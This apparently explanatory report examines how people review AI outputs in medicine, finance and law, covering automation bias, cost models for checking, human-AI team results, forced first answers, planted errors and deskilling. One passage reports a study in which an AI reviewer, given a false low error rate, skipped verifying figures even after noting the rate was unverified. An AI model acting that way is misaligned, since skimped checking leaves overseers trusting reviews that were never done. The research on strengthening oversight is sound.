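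Outcomes can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, patients who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted a prescription and got one. If a clinician follows an alert and doesn't prescribe an antibiotic, the patient may be more likely to go to another clinic. A study that treats such visits as failures would then count good care against the AI.

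Breast screening has a similar gap. The sensitivities and interval cancers in MASAI imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused illness, in which case treating them does harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many of each there were.

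An organisation that installs an AI reviewer will rarely have enough patients or payments to measure harm directly, but it can measure the steps that come before harm. Running the reviewer in shadow mode shows how often it would raise an alert. Experts can then estimate how many errors it misses by checking a random sample of both the work it passed and the work it flagged. After launch, the organisation can track how many correct alerts lead to a correction in time. Penda's managers used a similar measure to discover that staff were leaving most early alerts unresolved.

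## People checking the AI: automation bias and complacency

To catch a wrong dose in an AI's draft order, a doctor has to open the patient's chart, work out the dose and trust that figure over the draft. Automation complacency makes the doctor less likely to open the chart, and automation bias makes them more likely to approve the draft even if the chart contradicts it. Doctors can also make the opposite error and change a correct dose to a wrong one.

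### Attention moves away from a system that rarely fails

Engineers install automatic control because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) gave two reasons to expect problems with this arrangement. She cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. And if a computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

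Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Nurses can likewise sign for a double-check without looking closely. Bainbridge also warned that people who only monitor a process lose the skill of running it. A doctor who no longer works out doses may get worse at recognising a wrong one.

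To measure how attention drifts, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

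After about 20 minutes, participants whose system performed at a constant level were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose system's performance varied. Some of the constant systems were consistently poor, so a good record cannot fully explain the missed failures. People seem to decide how much attention a system needs and then stop reconsidering, unless its performance keeps changing.

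When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. The sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit may still hold. But few operators only monitor. A pharmacist with forty orders waiting has to divide their attention between careful checks and other work.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

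### Advice replaces the search for evidence

People also miss problems when they rely on an automated aid to detect them. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who relied on their instruments alone did better.

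*Automation*, a report on this comparison for NASA, adds that both groups faced the same events, so the aid itself, rather than general inattentiveness, must have caused at least the omission errors. However, it also reports that the students with the aid did modestly better when the aid worked properly.

The value of such an aid therefore depends on how often it fails. If it raises the share of events that people handle correctly by 2 percentage points when it works and lowers that share by 40 points when it fails, it helps overall as long as it fails in fewer than about 5% of events (2 / 42). Researchers have to plant failures to study them, so an experiment can make an aid look worse than it would be in daily use.

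An operator may follow wrong advice without checking other evidence, check the evidence and explain it away, or look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found signs of something similar to the last of these in airline pilots who described their decisions after simulated flights. The pilots often "remembered" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A doctor who says after an error that the chart seemed to support the AI's dose may likewise be sincere but wrong about what the chart showed.

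### When skipping a check makes sense

An operator who skips a check is not necessarily careless. The earlier rule for a second person applies here too. If p is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error goes through and c the cost of the check, checking pays when

p × d × L > c.

If a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error takes 100 minutes to fix, checking saves time only when the AI is wrong more than 6.25% of the time (5 / (0.8 × 100)). If 5 drafts in 100 are wrong, checking all 100 takes 500 minutes and misses one error, which takes another 100 minutes to fix. That total of 600 minutes is more than the 500 it would take to skip the checks and fix all five errors.

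Operators have less reason to check the AI when other people bear most of the loss from an error. If the operator bears only 10 of the 100 minutes lost, checking saves the operator time only if the AI is wrong more than 62.5% of the time. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, each skipped check saves the operator an average of 3.4 minutes and loses other people an average of 14.4 minutes. When the error is a wrong dose, the patient bears nearly all of the harm. Most doctors care a great deal about that harm, so their own L is larger than the time they would lose. A payments clerk who never hears what happened to a wrong payment has less reason to count the harm to others.

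In Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, the operator also chooses how long to check. If an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/5), so each extra minute finds less than the one before. Suppose that a found error takes 10 minutes to repair and a missed one costs 600. The checking time that minimises the total cost is then

V = 5 × ln(p / 0.0085),

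where 0.0085 is 5 / (600 − 10). If p is below 0.85%, the operator should not check at all. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the operator should check for about 12 minutes. If the AI improves and is wrong only 2% of the time, about 4 minutes is enough. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. An organisation that buys a more accurate model in the hope of fewer errors may therefore just get the same number of errors faster, unless it also makes checking easier.

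All of this assumes that the operator knows how often the AI is wrong. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time overall may be wrong 20% of the time on one unusual kind of case, so an average can mislead. The organisation can estimate the error rate by auditing drafts thoroughly. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 6.25%, it needs 47 audited drafts in a row without an error, since 0.9375^47 is just under 0.05. For Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, it needs 352 in a row.

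Lijo also tested how an AI reviewer makes this choice. One Claude model drafted short financial briefs with nine figures each, and another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed them and could look up each figure in the company's accounts. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the drafts contained an error (27 minutes / 600 minutes).

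When Lijo told the reviewer that 2% of drafts contained an error, the reviewer checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5% it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always did. At 2%, skipping the check was reasonable because a full check would have taken 27 minutes to avoid an expected loss of 12 minutes. A single lookup would have been better than skipping by about a minute.

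The reviewer did badly when it was given the wrong error rate. Lijo told it that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs had a wrong figure, compared with none when Lijo gave it the true rate. Instructing the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

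The test shows that a reviewer can miss errors without being bored, tired or distracted, though it provides no direct evidence about people. Telling operators that a system is "99% accurate" could also lead them to miss errors if the system is less accurate on their own cases.

### When ChatGPT's advice was wrong

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

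Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received only correct recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some wrong ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

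The errors probably lowered scores by more than 14 points in the three cases that contained them. If they had no effect on the other cases, the loss was about 28 points per affected case. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors misled only those physicians, their scores fell by about 40 points on each affected case.

The trial is weaker evidence about training because every physician had taken the course. The results show that 20 hours of training did not remove the problem, but the training might have reduced it.

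Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the physicians might have done just as badly if the same errors had come from a colleague or a textbook. If so, the trial measured the harm from bad advice in general, not automation bias specifically. The objection is a good one, because the comparison group got correct advice from the same source, so the trial didn't compare sources.

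To settle the question, a trial would need a group of physicians who receive the same wrong recommendations but believe a human specialist wrote them. If they score better than the ChatGPT group, the difference is automation bias, and if they score as badly, the source does not matter. Another group with no recommendations would show how well physicians do alone. The trial would need many more than 44 physicians, because the difference between two sources of wrong advice is likely to be smaller than that between right and wrong advice.

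Wrong advice does the patient the same harm in either case, but how a hospital can prevent that harm depends on the cause. If physicians defer to ChatGPT because it is a computer, reminding them that it makes mistakes could help. If they would believe any plausible recommendation, they need some way to check it. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about how accurate ChatGPT was likely to be raised scores by 7.6 points. This does not establish which cause is responsible, because similar cues might also work for a colleague's advice.

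*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that measured how they performed without help. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. So people sometimes abandon a correct answer they would have reached alone. The simulation did not compare AI advice with advice from a colleague.

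The largest drops come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supplied rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This study also compared wrong advice with right advice, so the same objection applies.

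Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. Researchers analysed the specialists' notes and could not tell which consultations had involved the chatbot, so the doctors were evidently not copying its output. But nobody had planted errors in that output, so the trial cannot show how the doctors would have handled a confidently worded wrong answer.

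### What people catch when they do check

Whether a person catches an error depends a lot on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Participants believed the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had written them to include the mistakes that language models typically make. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

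The table applies the earlier 5-minute check and 100-minute loss to each detection rate.

| Error in the suggestion | Share of people who caught it | Checking pays if this error occurs in more than |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented figure | 82% | 6.1% of drafts |
| Real figure for the wrong year or category | about 77% | 6.5% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% | 16.1% |

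Most people accepted figures that broke the rules, even though the rules were explained in the instructions and shown at the bottom of every screen. This resembles the Revlon payment, which three people approved because they all misunderstood how the software worked. Telling such reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help much, because they can compare two numbers correctly and still not know which one the rules call for.

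More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so participants had plenty of practice at finding errors. People who see one error in fifty drafts may do worse. On the other hand, the participants were online workers earning about £2 for the task, and a specialist would know the rules better.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's figure on the screen. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but wrong AI figures overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% found in other medical fields. Some of those changes might have happened without the AI, because people who repeat an estimate after two weeks rarely give exactly the same answer.

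The researchers also looked at how far the AI's figure pulled the experts' estimates. A common measure is

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the AI's estimate has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. This can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than either. But the experts could not tell when to give the AI less weight.

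### Whether people and AI do better together

When a person reviews an AI's answers and either keeps or changes them, the combined result depends on two things:

Combined accuracy = AI's accuracy + errors the person fixes − correct answers the person spoils,

with each term as a share of all answers. Suppose an AI gets 90 answers in 100 right. A reviewer who fixes 4 of the 10 wrong answers but spoils 6 of the 90 correct ones brings the total down to 88. The reviewer has caught 40% of the errors, and the organisation would still have done better without the review.

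Experiments suggest that this happens often. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, summarises how the result varied. Human-AI combinations showed losses in decision-making tasks and gains in content-creation tasks. They tended to do better than both the person and the AI when the person was better alone, and worse than the AI when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

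Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. From 420 papers, they estimated that people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

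The pattern has therefore held despite a change of technology, though the comparison with AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured how AI performed alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to any one hospital or bank. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task, which is different from one approving the other's work. But this is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

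Some human-AI teams do outperform the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Working with GPT-4o raised their scores by 24 points on average, enough to beat GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve. However, GPT-4o is now an old model, and people have less to add to a model that is nearly always right.

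*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined where people could improve on an AI's answers. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants answered 1,886 questions on subjects from science to spotting deception. On the questions used to test ways of combining their answers, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of questions. Sending those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Choosing between the AI's and the participants' answers based on how confident each was raised it to only 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

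The researchers then focused on 191 questions where the AI was least confident. People working alone got 28.4% right. When they saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, they got 38.3% right, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The test used 122 of these questions, so the lead over the AI was less than one question.

Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted the AI's correct answers. Where the AI was right, seeing its suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. A manager who saw only the overall figures might wrongly conclude that the reviewers were catching the AI's errors. Specialists would presumably catch more than online participants, but an organisation can find out only by separately scoring the cases where the AI was wrong.

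### Ignoring correct advice

When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they must be rejecting some of its correct answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with ordinary reference sources, although GPT-4 did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement. The Kenyan clinicians who left red alerts unresolved made a similar error, since physicians judged most of the advice in those alerts safe and appropriate.

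One cause is that people judge software harshly after seeing it fail. Earlier research found that people abandon simple algorithms after minor mistakes they would forgive in a human adviser, which is called algorithm aversion. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether this also happens with generative AI. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid to use the AI on a new diagram, and those who used it earned $0.50 if it succeeded.

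People who had seen one failure bid $0.27 on average, those who had seen three bid $0.24, and those who had seen five bid $0.21. If the AI kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance to use it was worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 respectively. All three groups bid less than that on average, and the group that had seen the fewest failures undervalued the AI most. Some participants may have doubted their ability to write their own instructions for the AI, as the task required, or disliked the risk of losing money, and either would explain part of the gap. Whether the AI had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

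False alarms also teach people to ignore a system, as they do with drug alerts. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Victor Riley, calls over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". It says false alarms often cause disuse, and faults designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the problem is.

People sometimes reject a correct answer because they only partly understand the task. In the emissions experiment, one correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. Only 21% of participants accepted the suggestion.

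An operator who distrusts the system can also end up doing the work twice. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

### What makes each failure likelier

Many things that make people less likely to accept a wrong answer also make them more likely to reject a correct one. Beck and colleagues measured both kinds of error while randomly varying whether participants had to type in the correct figure after rejecting a suggestion, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. A week earlier, they had also asked some participants about their attitudes to AI.

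| Condition | Accepting wrong suggestions | Rejecting correct suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Had to type the correct figure | More often | Less often |
| First three suggestions were wrong | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bonus for the most accurate | No clear change | No clear change |
| Favourable attitude to AI | More often | Less often |

Having to type a correction makes rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it, so people reject fewer suggestions. The paper presents this as a danger, but overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and there was no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The requirement seems to have discouraged mistaken rejections about as much as justified ones.

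The three wrong suggestions at the start had no effect, but failures lowered the bids in the diagram experiment. One likely reason is that Anthis and colleagues showed people a summary of the AI's failures, while Beck's participants had to notice the errors themselves and could not adjust their trust to any they missed. Consistent with this, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 meta-analysis, found that human–AI combinations did better in experiments that both told people how their decisions had turned out and explained the AI's advice.

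The evidence on explanations alone is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Both could be true if explanations make people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. That would help when the AI is usually right but do harm in the cases where it is wrong.

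Time pressure makes people rely on the AI more. In the pathology study, it did not make experts abandon correct estimates for wrong AI figures more often, but the resulting errors were larger. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. In the mammogram study, experienced radiologists were also better at resisting wrong advice, but they still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong.

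In a later flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a trained person can question a recommendation on the screen, but nothing there prompts them to look for an event the system has not flagged. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

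Mosier and colleagues found that telling some pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This does not show that an organisation could produce the same effect by stressing responsibility, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

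Sceptical participants did best in Beck's experiment, but four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptical reviewer misses 20% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of correct ones, while a trusting reviewer misses 35% and rejects 8%. If 57 answers in 100 are wrong, as in that experiment, the sceptic makes about 18 wrong decisions and the trusting reviewer about 23. If only 2 in 100 are wrong, the sceptic makes about 15 and the trusting reviewer about 9. The trusting reviewer is then the better choice, unless accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. With a drug dose it often does, since rejecting a correct answer may only mean spending a few minutes checking it again.

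## Ways to keep a reviewer attentive and independent

Reviewers who become more suspicious of an AI accept fewer of its wrong answers but also reject more of its correct ones. To do better on both, an organisation has to change how the review works. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024), a commentary for doctors, argues that watchfulness alone is an unreliable safeguard and suggests designing systems to support it.

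### Who answers first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having doctors diagnose a patient before seeing an AI's opinion with having them do so afterward. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions.

In the AI-first group, doctors pasted the case into the AI and read its suggestions before giving their own answers. In the AI-second group, they answered using only ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare the two sets of answers and criticise each diagnosis. Physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

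| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI-second group scored 75% before its doctors saw the AI's opinion. With AI, both groups scored significantly higher than that. The 3-point gap between them could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points.

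When the AI came second, it often repeated the doctor's ideas. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases. In AI-first cases, where the AI had not seen the doctors' answers, all three matched in only 3%, so the AI rarely reached the same three diagnoses by itself.

The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but that answer was in the same message as the case, and a language model's output can depend on anything in the text it receives. This made the second opinion a primed check, like most of the nurses' double-checks in Sydney. The sample was small, came from only two of the six cases, and was not part of the original plan. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 14 matches in 29 cases and one in 29.

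To keep the model's first answer independent of the doctor's, the software would send the model only the case and save its reply, while the doctor answers separately. A second request would then give the model both answers to compare. This adds one request per case. Both answers could still be wrong if the patient's notes are wrong.

Despite the similar overall scores, the AI-first group did 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions most likely to affect a patient. One likely reason is that the AI was better at these cases than unaided doctors, so doctors gained by relying on it more. Doctors in the AI-first group also had no earlier answer of their own to defend, and their answers had not influenced the AI's suggestions. Technical problems may have contributed, since the AI left out the comparison in 10% of AI-second cases.

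Seeing the AI's advice second still helped, with scores on these decisions rising in 52 cases and falling in 12. But the researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the trial does not establish which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

### Forced first answers

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. One way to do this is to make people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Hospitals already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, and later tests followed their approach.

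In one experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. A comparison group had no AI.

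When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Forcing hardly changed accuracy across all the meals, which was 57% with it and 56% without. On its own, a 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong would have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. People in the forcing groups probably also rejected more correct suggestions. These figures imply that they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for the others. If a mistake is equally harmful whether the AI was right or wrong, forcing would help overall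 only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five (5 / (19 + 5)).

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a forced first answer to a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex and tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions. Participants who enjoy mental effort benefited more on average.

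Experts may respond differently from online participants. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterward. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who ignored it missed chances to correct their own errors. But the radiologists who saw its advice from the start improved only slightly, because they also followed some of its errors.

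Answering first did not make the radiologists slower, but they found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. That is worrying, because disagreement is a good reason to ask someone else.

Forcing designs have not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental effort and make them perform worse.

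A first answer is more useful if the software compares it with the AI's and sends disagreements to a third person. Suppose a doctor gets 10 doses in 100 wrong, the AI gets 5 in 100 wrong, and their errors are independent. Exactly one of them is wrong in 14 cases per 100 (10 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.90), and the third person would see all of these. Both are wrong in only one case in 200, and the third person would see that case too if their answers differed. That is a large improvement, but the third person has to resolve 14 disagreements per 100 doses. To limit the work, a hospital could ask for first answers only on dangerous drugs, and only for the dose.

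### Links to the source

Besides forcing reviewers to think before they accept an answer, a deployment can make the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. The earlier model of checking time supports the same approach. Shortening a check from five minutes to one lowers the AI error rate above which checking saves time from 6.25% to 1.25%.

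Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool on this principle for the Superior Court of Los Angeles, described in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit. The court receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments over debts, and its lawyers have about four minutes to check each against more than a dozen legal requirements. In 188 cases the court had approved, the researchers found defects that should have prevented the judgment in 4% and inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in 10%.

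The tool retrieves the pages that seem relevant to a requirement, and a language model picks out quotations and tables from them. The software then looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model writes its recommendation only after this check, with links to the highlighted passages. A reviewer can click on a claimed payment date and see it in the creditor's document.

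The researchers tested the tool with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases with or without it. With the tool, average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact.

| Requirement | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Time saved |
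|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the creditor sued in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

Accuracy on the last requirement barely changed, but students with the tool caught 17 of 18 defects there, compared with 11 without it. They also rejected slightly more valid requests. On defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, they caught 9 of 11 with the tool and 8 of 11 without it.

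Students corrected most of the tool's errors but still accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The trial also had no group that saw the AI's recommendations without links, so the links may account for only part of the improvement. Court lawyers have more practice than the students and less time per case, which could make the benefit larger or smaller.

A link lets a reviewer confirm that a passage exists, but not that the AI found every relevant one. If the tool cites one payment date and overlooks a page with a different one, a reviewer who follows the link will see a real quotation and may stop checking. The court would still need someone to read some files in full. Links also work better for checking facts than judgements, because no single passage can establish that a treatment is right for a patient.

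### Planted errors

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images of simulated luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

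Threats are even rarer in security screening. According to ASIS International, a trade association for security professionals, 99.9% of the items in airport and cargo screening are harmless. ASIS says attention typically drops after about 20 minutes, so many regulators limit how long a screener may study images without a break. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of the same loss of attention when clinicians review an AI that rarely makes errors.

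Airports try to counter this with software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat and, if so, reveals that it was not real. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback, and the airport learns how many they miss.

An organisation could do the same with AI drafts. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 5 errors and a reviewer catches 3. Adding 20 drafts with planted errors raises the share of drafts with an error from 0.5% to about 2.5%. If each review takes 5 minutes, the extra drafts take 100 minutes. If the reviewer becomes more attentive and catches 4 of the real errors, the organisation has spent those 100 minutes, plus the time to write the planted errors, to catch one more real error. The software also has to remove every planted error before it can take effect, because a fake overdose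 that reaches a real patient would be worse than not testing the reviewer.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose using planted errors to measure reviewers' skill, which practice and training would then maintain. The share of errors caught is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. They use a standard measure that also counts false alarms:

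d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work rejected),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of correct work scores 1.645. So does one who catches 78.9% and rejects 20%. The second reviewer catches more errors only by being more suspicious, and is no better at telling right from wrong.

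Gan and Gan would test reviewers with and without their usual AI checker, and test the checker alone on the same cases. Comparing the results shows how much the checker adds and whether reviewers use it well. Repeating the checker's test on recent work can also show whether it has become less accurate.

The tests have to be large. With 100 cases containing errors and 100 without, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. That is enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of errors from one who catches 90%, but not to detect a gradual decline. If a manager plants only 20 errors and the reviewer catches 16, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between 56% and 94%.

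Planted errors show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Before the Revlon payment, Citibank could have tested its staff with wrong amounts and wrong account numbers, and they might have caught every one. They would still have approved the payment, because they misunderstood which fields to fill in. A test writer with the same misunderstanding would not have included that error. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases and so do better on tests than on real work. To find the errors that the tests leave out, the organisation has to audit a random sample of real work and add any new kinds of error to the next test.

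### Losing the skill to check

The best-known evidence for the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors then had the tool on some days but not others.

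In the three months before the AI tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, 6.0 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

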